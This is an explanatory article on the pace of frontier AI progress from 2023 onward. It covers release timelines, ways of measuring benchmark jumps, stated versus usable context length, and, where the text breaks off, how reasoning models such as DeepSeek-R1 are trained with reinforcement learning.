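# The pace of capability progress across frontier AI models, 2023 to 2025

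## The model families of 2023 to 2025 and ways to measure a jump

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose measured capability is at or near the best available on the day of its release. From 2023 to 2025, most frontier models came from three companies: OpenAI, whose GPT models run the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini. Each company releases its models in families whose members share a name or version number, such as Claude 3 or Gemini 2.5.

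GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual baseline for comparisons, partly because it stayed ahead for so long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

### How developers build and test a model

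A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens come to about 750 English words, but the ratio varies with the language and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) compares an old and a new tokenizer on a one-sentence greeting. The new tokenizer cut the English version from 27 tokens to 24 and the Gujarati version from 145 to 33. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one request, so a window of the same size could hold more than four times as much of that Gujarati text with the new tokenizer.

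In pre-training, the first of two training stages, the model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of documents, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the prediction error L falls as training computation C increases, following the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the error that no amount of computation removes. OpenAI fitted this curve to smaller models, trained with up to ten thousand times less computation than GPT-4, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. Such regularity made a larger training run the obvious route to a better model. Prediction error is not the same as capability, though, and OpenAI noted that some abilities remained hard to forecast.

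Post-training comes next, and for GPT-4 it relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and further training makes the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. On average, GPT-4 scored about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before this training as after it. Post-training took on a larger role in September 2024 with o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. For o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported a further tenfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning.

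Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, HumanEval has short programming tasks in Python, and GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions. A score can mislead if the model was trained on the test material. OpenAI found that parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, and dropped it from the results. It also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems that accompany GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics, so GPT-4's score of 92.0% on that test is not directly comparable with GPT-3.5's 57.1%.

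Even a clean benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they all score close to 100%. This is called saturation. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 67.0% on HumanEval. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, o3 had reached 93% on MMLU and the smaller o4-mini 99% on HumanEval. Most tests on which GPT-3 had earned a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 appeared, so hardly any can be used to compare all three generations. Epoch AI therefore compared GPT-3 with GPT-4 on one set of tests and GPT-4 with GPT-5 on another, choosing tests that were widely cited at the time and on which the older model did badly. That choice favours large gains in both comparisons. The results support the claim that each step was large by the standards of its day, but they cannot show which step was larger.

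### The main families and their dates

Each date below marks the first release of any model in the family. Willison (2023) quotes OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement under the date 14 March, and *OpenAI DevDay* (Crouse, 2023) reports the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the other exact dates come from OpenAI's announcements and Epoch AI's records. Where only a month is given, it is the month of the developer's public announcement.

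| Developer | Family | First release | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Images as well as text as input; large gains on exams written for people |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | Context window of 128,000 tokens; input at a third of GPT-4's price |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | One network for text, images and sound; half the price of GPT-4 Turbo |
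| OpenAI | o1 | 12 September 2024 (preview) | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | Use of tools and images in the course of reasoning |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | A fast model and a reasoning model behind one name, with a router between them |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Focus on professional work and long-running agents |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | First Claude open to the public on Anthropic's own chat site |
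| Anthropic | Claude 3 | March 2024 | Three sizes (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus); image input |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | 20 June 2024 | A mid-size Sonnet that outscored the older, larger Opus |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | Optional reasoning within a single model |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | Tool use during reasoning; longer coding tasks |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Three sizes over eight weeks, ending with Opus on 24 November |
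| Google | Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Training on text, images and sound together from the start |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | Context window of 1 million tokens, at first for selected testers |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | Images and speech as output; design for use in agents |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | March 2025 | Reasoning built into the main models |
| Google | Gemini 3 | 18 November 2025 | Stronger reasoning and image understanding; in Google Search from the first day |
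| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Reasoning model that anyone may download and run |
| Meta | Llama 4 | April 2025 | Downloadable models with image input; a stated window of 10 million tokens for one version |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Level with o3 on the ECI |

Measuring the time between models requires choosing which date to use for each one. Epoch AI's records give two dates for o3, 20 December 2024 for its publication and 16 April 2025 for its release, and the gap between them is about as long as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. For Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI lists 29 February 2024, the date in the model's version name, which is a few days before Anthropic announced it. A difference of a few days hardly matters over three years, but a difference of four months can considerably change the apparent speed of progress over a short interval.

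### Why a version number is a poor unit

Up to GPT-4, a new whole number in the GPT series indicated a roughly hundredfold increase in scale, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to develop than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

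A larger model was not always the better product either. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". This was users' nickname for the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released under the same name as the earlier version even though their abilities differed.

A change in training method led OpenAI to give o1 a new name. OpenAI (2024) judged the advance in complex reasoning large enough to justify "resetting the counter back to 1". In the same announcement, it conceded that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term, because the o1 preview could not browse the web or accept files and images. GPT-4o had brought almost no gain on the most closely watched tests. By OpenAI's account, it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and improved on it in other languages,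 images, sound, speed and price.

GPT-5 was largely a product decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes several models and a router that sends each question to one of them. It lists the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents not having to choose between models as a benefit to users. Someone who had only ever used GPT-4o could therefore use a reasoning model for the first time, while a regular o3 user got a newer version of one.

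When measuring a jump, the choice of baseline matters as much as the model's name. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Wildeford compared the model with its rivals of that summer and found a small improvement. It was about level with Gemini and Grok on GPQA, and no better than Grok 4 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4, released more than two years earlier, and found a dramatic improvement. These findings do not conflict, because they use different baselines.

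Decimal steps in version numbers are no more uniform than whole-number steps. In Epoch AI's records, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.8. The first step of 0.1 coincided with no measurable change and the second, four weeks later, with a gain of about four points, though the uncertainty ranges of all three models overlap. The programmer Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, noted that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, while GPT-5.2's was August 2025. He also noted reports that OpenAI had declared a "code red" over competition from Gemini 3 ten days before the launch of GPT-5.2. If those reports are right, a rival's release influenced the timing, whatever the state of the research.

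### Four ways to state a jump

A jump is the difference in measured capability between two named models. The simplest way to state one is in percentage points, the new score minus the old. Points are easy to read, but a gain of a given size counts the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI, which used points for its GPT-5 comparison, acknowledged that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%.

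The share of errors removed captures part of that difference. If the score rises from p to q, both written as fractions, the share is (q − p)/(1 − p). This figure often matters most to someone who checks a model's work, because it is the proportion by which they can expect mistakes to fall.

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The jump is the new log-odds minus the old. At 50% the odds are even, so the log-odds are zero. A model that scores 90% gets nine answers right for each one wrong, and a model that scores 95% gets nineteen. Equal jumps on this scale multiply the odds by the same factor, whatever the starting score.

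The table covers the two hypothetical cases and then three benchmarks from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. The last benchmark, HellaSwag, tests common sense about everyday events.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Errors removed | Log-odds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4: 48.1% to 67.0% | 18.9 | 36% | 0.78 |
| MMLU, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4: 70.0% to 86.4% | 16.4 | 55% | 1.00 |
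| HellaSwag, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4: 85.5% to 95.3% | 9.8 | 68% | 1.24 |

GPT-4 made its largest gain of the three on HumanEval and its smallest on HellaSwag, measured in percentage points. The order reverses when gains are measured by the share of errors eliminated or by log-odds. A writer can therefore cite accurate numbers to show that progress was fastest in programming or that it was slowest there.

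Log-odds can make small differences look large near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises a model's score from 98% to 99% and adds 0.70 to its log-odds, nearly as much as a rise from 90% to 95%. If the answer key contains a mistake or two, a difference of that size may mean nothing. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem at the bottom, where a model that guesses among four options already scores about 25%.

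The measured size of a jump depends on the choice of test, whatever formula is used. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* compares that model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. o1-preview scored 82% to GPT-4o's 51% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, but the two were almost level on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, at 50% and 49%. OpenAI's announcement reported a larger gap, 83% against 13% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the higher figure appears to belong to the next version, then still in development, and not to the preview released that day. Exams can also overstate the difference that people notice. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5, yet people preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts from users.

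A fourth way is to measure a jump as a multiple of task length. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Unlike a percentage of correct answers, task length has no ceiling at 100%, so the same measure can span all three generations, provided evaluators keep finding tasks long enough to test the best model.

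### Jump, pace and acceleration

Pace is capability gained per unit of time, so pace and the size of a jump can move in opposite directions. The 36-fold jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 5.2 doublings in some 33 months, or one doubling roughly every six and a half months. The 25-fold jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one doubling roughly every six months. The later jump was smaller, but the pace was, if anything, slightly higher. The difference in pace is too small to support any conclusion, and Epoch AI considers both jumps consistent with the longer-term trend.

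The number of releases does not affect the measured pace. A developer that gains six index points in a year with one model has the same pace as one that gains two points with each of three models that year. More frequent releases give users each improvement sooner and in smaller steps, which may feel faster.

Two models are enough to measure a jump and, with their dates, an average pace. Acceleration is a change in pace, so showing it takes at least three dated measurements on the same scale. Whether progress is accelerating also depends on whether it is measured in hours or in multiples. If the time horizon doubles every six months, it goes from one hour to two and then from two hours to four, so each half-year adds more hours than the last. Measured in multiples, that pace is steady, and progress accelerates only when the doubling time gets shorter. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best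 ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October of that year. These changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, though the timing alone does not establish the cause.

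## Context length as stated and as tested

Developers publish each model's context window as a number of tokens, so it is easy to compare across model families. But a model can accept a 500-page document and still fail to answer a question about page 300. Stated windows grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and mid-2025, and in 2026 the main developers settled near 1 million tokens. Usable context length, defined here as the longest input at which a model still scores 80% on a given test, started far lower than the stated window and grew later.

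### From 8,000 tokens to 10 million

In 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-4 in two versions, with context windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, or about 6,000 and 24,000 English words. Anthropic's Claude 2 took 100,000 tokens that July, roughly the length of the first Harry Potter novel, and Claude 2.1 doubled that in November. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 1 million tokens in February 2024 and 2 million by May. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, has the longest stated window of the period, at 10 million tokens.

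Companies often announced longer context windows than customers could buy. Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, recorded that the general release of Gemini 1.5 would have a window of 128,000 tokens instead of the full million. Anthropic announced in March 2024 that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than 1 million tokens, but sold them with 200,000. It made a million-token window more widely available in August 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4, at first only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit. The date a window went on sale therefore reflects a commercial decision as well as a technical one.

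Even so, the practical change was large. Steven Johnson, who works on Google's research tool NotebookLM, said in November 2024 that his team could fit about 1,500 words in the context window when they started in the summer of 2022, and 1.5 million by the time he spoke.

### What limits the length

Nearly all these models are transformers, networks that relate the tokens of a text to one another through attention. For every token, each layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values according to how well the keys match. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples this part of the work, while the rest of the computation only doubles.

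In Llama 3.1 70B, whose design Meta has published, attention to earlier tokens takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model at around 53,000 tokens. The model has about 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 140 billion. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token (4 × 80 layers × a width of 8,192). If the model could accept a million tokens, attention for the last one would take about nineteen times as much arithmetic as everything else.

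Memory is a separate limit. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the software keeps them in a store, the KV cache. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values in each, every key or value is 128 numbers long, and each number usually takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. A full window of 128,000 tokens takes 41.9 gigabytes. The parameters take about 140 gigabytes, but all users of a server can share them, whereas each conversation needs a cache of its own. At 1 million tokens the same design would need 328 gigabytes per conversation, and at 10 million about 3.3 terabytes. Meta had already economised here: the model has 64 query heads in each layer, and every eight of them share one set of keys and values. Without that sharing, 128,000 tokens would take 336 gigabytes.

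Alibaba released two small Qwen2.5 models with million-token windows in January 2025. According to Willison, running them at full length requires at least 120 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 7-billion-parameter version and 320 gigabytes for the 14-billion-parameter version.

The last limit is position encoding, the method by which a model represents the order of tokens. Llama and many other models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the result depends on the distance m − n. If training texts never exceeded 32,768 tokens, larger distances produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training, and the model's accuracy can collapse. A technique called YaRN slows the rotations so that long distances give angles within the range covered in training. Chroma's *Context Rot*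 (2025), a study of long inputs, used YaRN to extend the context length of Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens.

A developer can thus lengthen a context window partly by rescaling, but the model may perform worse at the added length than at the length it was trained on. Alibaba warned that its million-token models may become less accurate beyond 262,144 tokens on software without Alibaba's modifications.

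Developers passed some of the cost of long prompts on to users. In May 2024 Google charged $3.50 per million input tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and $7 for longer ones. Anthropic doubled the input price of Claude Sonnet 4 for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Google also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with 10 million tokens but, according to Epoch AI, chose not to release that version because of the expense.

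### Thirtyfold a year, then a plateau

Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval from 10-fold to 50-fold. Its data cover 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025. It selected the models whose windows were among the ten longest at release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date. The line accounts for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data.

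The rule for choosing models affects the slope of the line. The first ten models in the data all qualify automatically, including Llama 2 and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with context windows of only 4,000 tokens each, so the line starts low. In later years, models that match an existing record can also qualify, so the line can keep rising even when no model sets a new record.

Counting only the record context length gives a similar figure, about 24-fold a year, as it rose from 32,000 tokens in June 2023 to 10 million in April 2025. But that figure depends heavily on one model, Llama 4 Scout. Without it, the record stays at 2 million from May 2024 to the end of the data, and the average over the two years drops to about 8-fold a year. There were arguably signs of a plateau before the fit was published.

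If the trend continues, thirtyfold growth a year from 1 million tokens in June 2025 would lead to about 160 million by December 2026. Tenfold growth a year, the bottom of the interval, would lead to 32 million.

OpenAI's maximum stated context length grew by about 0.2% in more than a year and a half, from 1,047,576 tokens for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 to 1,050,000. OpenAI's *Compare models* gives the higher figure for GPT-5.5 and all three GPT-5.6 models, and a later version of the page gives it for both of its newest models. OpenAI's *Models* lists the same figure for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-5.3-Codex had a smaller limit of 400,000 tokens in February 2026.

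Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens for all four of the company's current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Haiku 5.5. Google offered 2 million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, then lowered the limit in later models. FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) reports that Google promised 2 million tokens "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept it at 1 million. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* gives an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens, and AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party guide, gives the same number for Gemini 4 Carbon.

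These figures are close, but they do not all measure the same thing. Gemini 3 Pro's limit applies only to input, with up to 65,536 tokens of output counted separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* divides the model's 1,050,000 tokens into at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. By Willison's figure, the older GPT-4.1 accepts more input, at 1,047,576 tokens.

One company, Subquadratic, did go further, announcing a window of 4 million tokens in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) on 2 December 2026. The model uses sparse attention, which compares each token with a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. By the company's measurements, the first token of an answer arrives after 10.28 seconds for an input of 1 million tokens and after 45 seconds for 4 million. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas it would take sixteen times as long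 if the time grew with the square of the input length. Even this window is an eighth of what the slowest growth in Epoch AI's interval would have produced.

So the extrapolation failed, by a factor of about 150 for the three largest developers. The fit can still be right about 2023 to 2025, since its interval accounts for uncertainty in the past slope but not for a change of direction. Epoch AI's discussion of the future was conditional. It wrote that large consequences could follow if the trends continued "even at a fraction of this pace", referring to windows of 10 billion tokens. By its estimate, a million tokens of screenshots cover about half an hour of work at a computer, and 10 billion would cover eight months.

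The reason the growth stopped is harder to establish. Cost is the obvious candidate, given the arithmetic above, but prices fell steeply and the maximum still did not rise. In March 2026 Anthropic dropped its surcharge on long prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Later that year two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, caught up with the maximum, offering about a million tokens at input prices starting from $0.10 per million.

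Most users may also have had little need for longer context windows. In October 2026, OpenAI raised the default context of GPT-6.1 Sol from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens in Work and in its coding tool Codex, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described the new default as the best balance for the great majority of users, although they could already choose up to 1 million tokens.

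Google's next large increase was in output length. Eastern Eye's *Google is giving its newest AI model a million-token memory* reports that Gemini 4 Argon can write up to 1 million tokens in one response, up from a previous limit of 64,000. Longer output gives a model more room for reasoning and extended tasks, but a trend fitted to input window sizes does not include this increase.

### Measuring how much of the window works

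The oldest common test of long inputs is the needle in a haystack, in which testers insert a sentence into a long, unrelated text and ask a question that the sentence answers. The result can depend heavily on how the request is worded. Claude 2.1 scored 27% on Anthropic's version of the test in December 2023. The score rose to 98% when Anthropic started the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context", which suggests the model had been able to use the information but mostly hadn't.

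Later models score almost perfectly on the basic needle test, largely because the question and needle tend to share words. Epoch AI therefore used two harder tests. The questions in Fiction.liveBench require some understanding of a story's plot, and the stories vary in length up to 192,000 tokens. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) uses a long conversation that contains several near-identical requests. The model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the second of two poems on the same subject. Epoch AI used the easiest setting, which has one distracting passage. Harder settings have three or seven.

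To get from scores to a length, Epoch AI fitted a line for each model on each test:

accuracy = a + b × ln(n),

where n is the input length in tokens and b is normally negative. Setting accuracy to 80% gives the usable length, n = exp((0.8 − a)/b). Epoch AI discarded results below 50 tokens and averaged the lengths from the two tests. These are some of the results, with Claude Opus 4 listed twice because Epoch AI had results for it with and without thinking tokens, the intermediate steps of a reasoning model.

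| Model | Release of tested version | Stated window | Usable length | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4, no thinking | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,530 | 1.3% |
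| Claude Opus 4, thinking | May 2025 | 200,000 | 10,562 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

The stated window is a very poor guide to the usable length. Llama 4 Scout has by far the largest window in the table but the smallest usable length. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 within days of each other, yet o3 has 50 times the usable length with a fifth of the window.

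Thinking tokens raised the figure for Claude Opus 4 about fourfold and those for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about fivefold. A plausible reason is that a model can first write out the relevant passages and then work from them, much as Claude 2.1 did better once it began by naming the most relevant sentence. But reasoning is not sufficient for a high figure, since the reasoning model o3-mini reached only 528 tokens.

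### How far to trust the 80% length

Llama 4 Scout's usable length of 464 tokens is roughly the point at which its fitted accuracy on these two tests falls below 80%. Accuracy may decline only slowly after that, so the figure does not mean that the model stops working after a page of text. The measure depends on both how well a model does the task on a short input and how quickly it gets worse as the input grows. A model that does poorly on the questions at any length will therefore have a very low usable length.

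The logarithm also turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in usable length. Epoch AI has two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the date 25 March 2025 in their version names. One has a usable length of 122,505 tokens and the other 13,643, a ninefold difference. Nine times the length is a little over three doublings, so if a model loses 2 percentage points of accuracy each time its input doubles, a difference of about 6 points in measured accuracy would explain the gap. Ordinary variation between test runs could produce much of that difference.

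Missing data may also contribute. Epoch AI had Fiction.liveBench results for 37 models and MRCR results for 49, but only 30 of the 56 models had both. For the other 26, Epoch AI estimated the missing result from the general relation between the two tests, which is loose (R² = 0.37).

The figure of 876,930 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro needs particular caution. It is the average of two lengths, so the two must add up to about 1.75 million. If the MRCR length was no longer than the model's window of 1,048,576 tokens, the Fiction.liveBench length must have been at least 705,000, more than three and a half times the longest story in the test. At least one of the two lengths is therefore well beyond what the testers could have observed. Epoch AI itself calls such extrapolations less reliable, and notes that on the hardest MRCR setting, with seven distracting passages, the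 same model stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

The usable context length of the top models grew very fast, but the data do not support a precise rate. Epoch AI reports that it rose more than 250-fold in nine months, and its fitted line implies 3,000-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. In Epoch's data, the best single model handled 6,855 tokens in September 2024, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 876,930, which is 128 times as many. Without that version, the best is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 141,892 tokens, a 21-fold rise in eight months.

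### Context Rot

Longer inputs often come with harder questions, so a drop in score may not be caused by length. Chroma designed a study, published in July 2025, to separate the two effects. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, keeping each task the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. Chroma makes a database for retrieving relevant passages, which is more valuable if models handle long inputs poorly, but it has released its code so that others can repeat the work.

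For the main experiment, the researchers used two haystacks, one of essays by the investor Paul Graham and one of research papers. They wrote a question for each, checked that the haystack did not already answer it, and wrote eight needles that answered it in wording ranging from close to the question's to distant from it. They then tested eight input lengths, with the needle at eleven positions. On short inputs, the better models could find even the needles with distant wording. Accuracy fell as the haystack grew, and fell faster for those needles. The needle's position made no notable difference.

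The researchers added distractors, sentences that resembled the answer but were not correct, such as advice from a college professor when the question concerned a college classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with a larger effect in longer texts. The Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a wrong one with confidence. Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences than when they left the essays coherent. Chroma offers no firm explanation.

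A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. In one condition the model received the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and in the other it received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Thinking improved results in both conditions but did not close the gap. Some of the loss came from caution, as when Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for two events although it did.

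All the models became less accurate even at copying text as it grew longer. The researchers asked them to reproduce a sequence of up to 10,000 words, all identical except one. The models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. Because the output lengthens along with the input, the result also reflects the difficulty of writing at length.

Developers who used these models had noticed similar problems. Paul Gauthier, creator of the coding tool aider, wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. The phrase "context rot" comes from a Hacker News user, who wrote in June 2025 that the problem began at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5. Both accounts are impressions from use, without a controlled comparison.

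Models also struggle when the answer depends on something missing. In AbsenceBench, which Willison described in June 2025, a model receives a text and a copy with parts removed, and must identify what is gone. The best model in his summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2% overall but only 30.9% on changes to computer code, which had at most 200 updated lines. AbsenceBench tentatively attributes the weakness to the attention mechanism, because a gap gives the model nothing to attend to.

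### Long inputs in 2026

By late 2026 developers were reporting much higher scores near the full length of the window. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* cites Google's result of 95.2% for that model on GraphWalks, with inputs between 256,000 and 1 million tokens. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a network of points, each labelled with a random string of characters, and the connections between them. The model must trace which points can be reached from a given starting point, which requires combining many separate lines of the input rather than finding one sentence.

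The score suggests that usable length had largely caught up with stated length on this kind of task. In mid-2025, most models had fallen below 80% on Fiction.liveBench before 192,000 tokens. However, the two tests are too different to calculate a growth rate from, and the 2026 figure is Google's own. A high score on GraphWalks is more impressive at longer lengths because the network grows with the input. But the test is easier in another respect, because its labels match exactly and it has none of the loosely worded questions and near-miss answers that models struggled with in Chroma's experiments.

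Subquadratic's results for SubQ Savant are similarly uneven. The company reports 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, which extends the needle-in-a-haystack test with multiple needles and chains of references. It reports 68% on LongBench v2, whose multiple-choice questions require reasoning over long documents.

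## Reasoning in science, mathematics and puzzle tests

The long-document tests that models still do poorly on mostly require several steps of reasoning. On shorter questions, reasoning improved greatly between 2023 and 2025. In mid-2023 GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science on which guessing gives about 25%. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 85%. Larger models account for part of that rise, but scores rose most sharply in late 2024, when developers began training models to work through a problem before answering.

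### From a direct answer to a chain of steps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers a hard problem immediately, it must do all the work in the few passes through the network that produce the answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it gets more passes, about 5,000 for a solution of 5,000 tokens, and it can reuse earlier results because they are part of the text from which it predicts the next token.

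GPT-4 could already benefit from writing out a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company went on to train this ability directly because GPT-4 was good at it. Pre-training only teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and worked solutions written by people often leave out the false starts and the checking. A model that imitates them can produce something that reads like a proof but ends in the wrong number.

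Reasoning models therefore go through a further stage of training, which rewards correct results:

1. A program gives the model a question with a known answer and has it write several attempts. The program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on test cases. It ignores the steps in between.
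3. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.
4. The cycle repeats with new questions, thousands of times.

During training, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or trying a second method, become more common because attempts that contain them earn more reward. The finished model writes a long chain of reasoning without being prompted to, so it uses more computation on each question.

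### DeepSeek-R1, before and after training

OpenAI has published few details of how it trained o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent process at the Chinese company DeepSeek, including its formulas and settings. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and trained a first version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions.

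For each question q, the program collects a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, and gives each a reward r. Most of the reward's information lies in whether the final answer is correct. A second part simply encourages the model to place its reasoning between two markers. The program then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

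If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly some but not all of the time.

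The program adjusts the parameters θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ) ],

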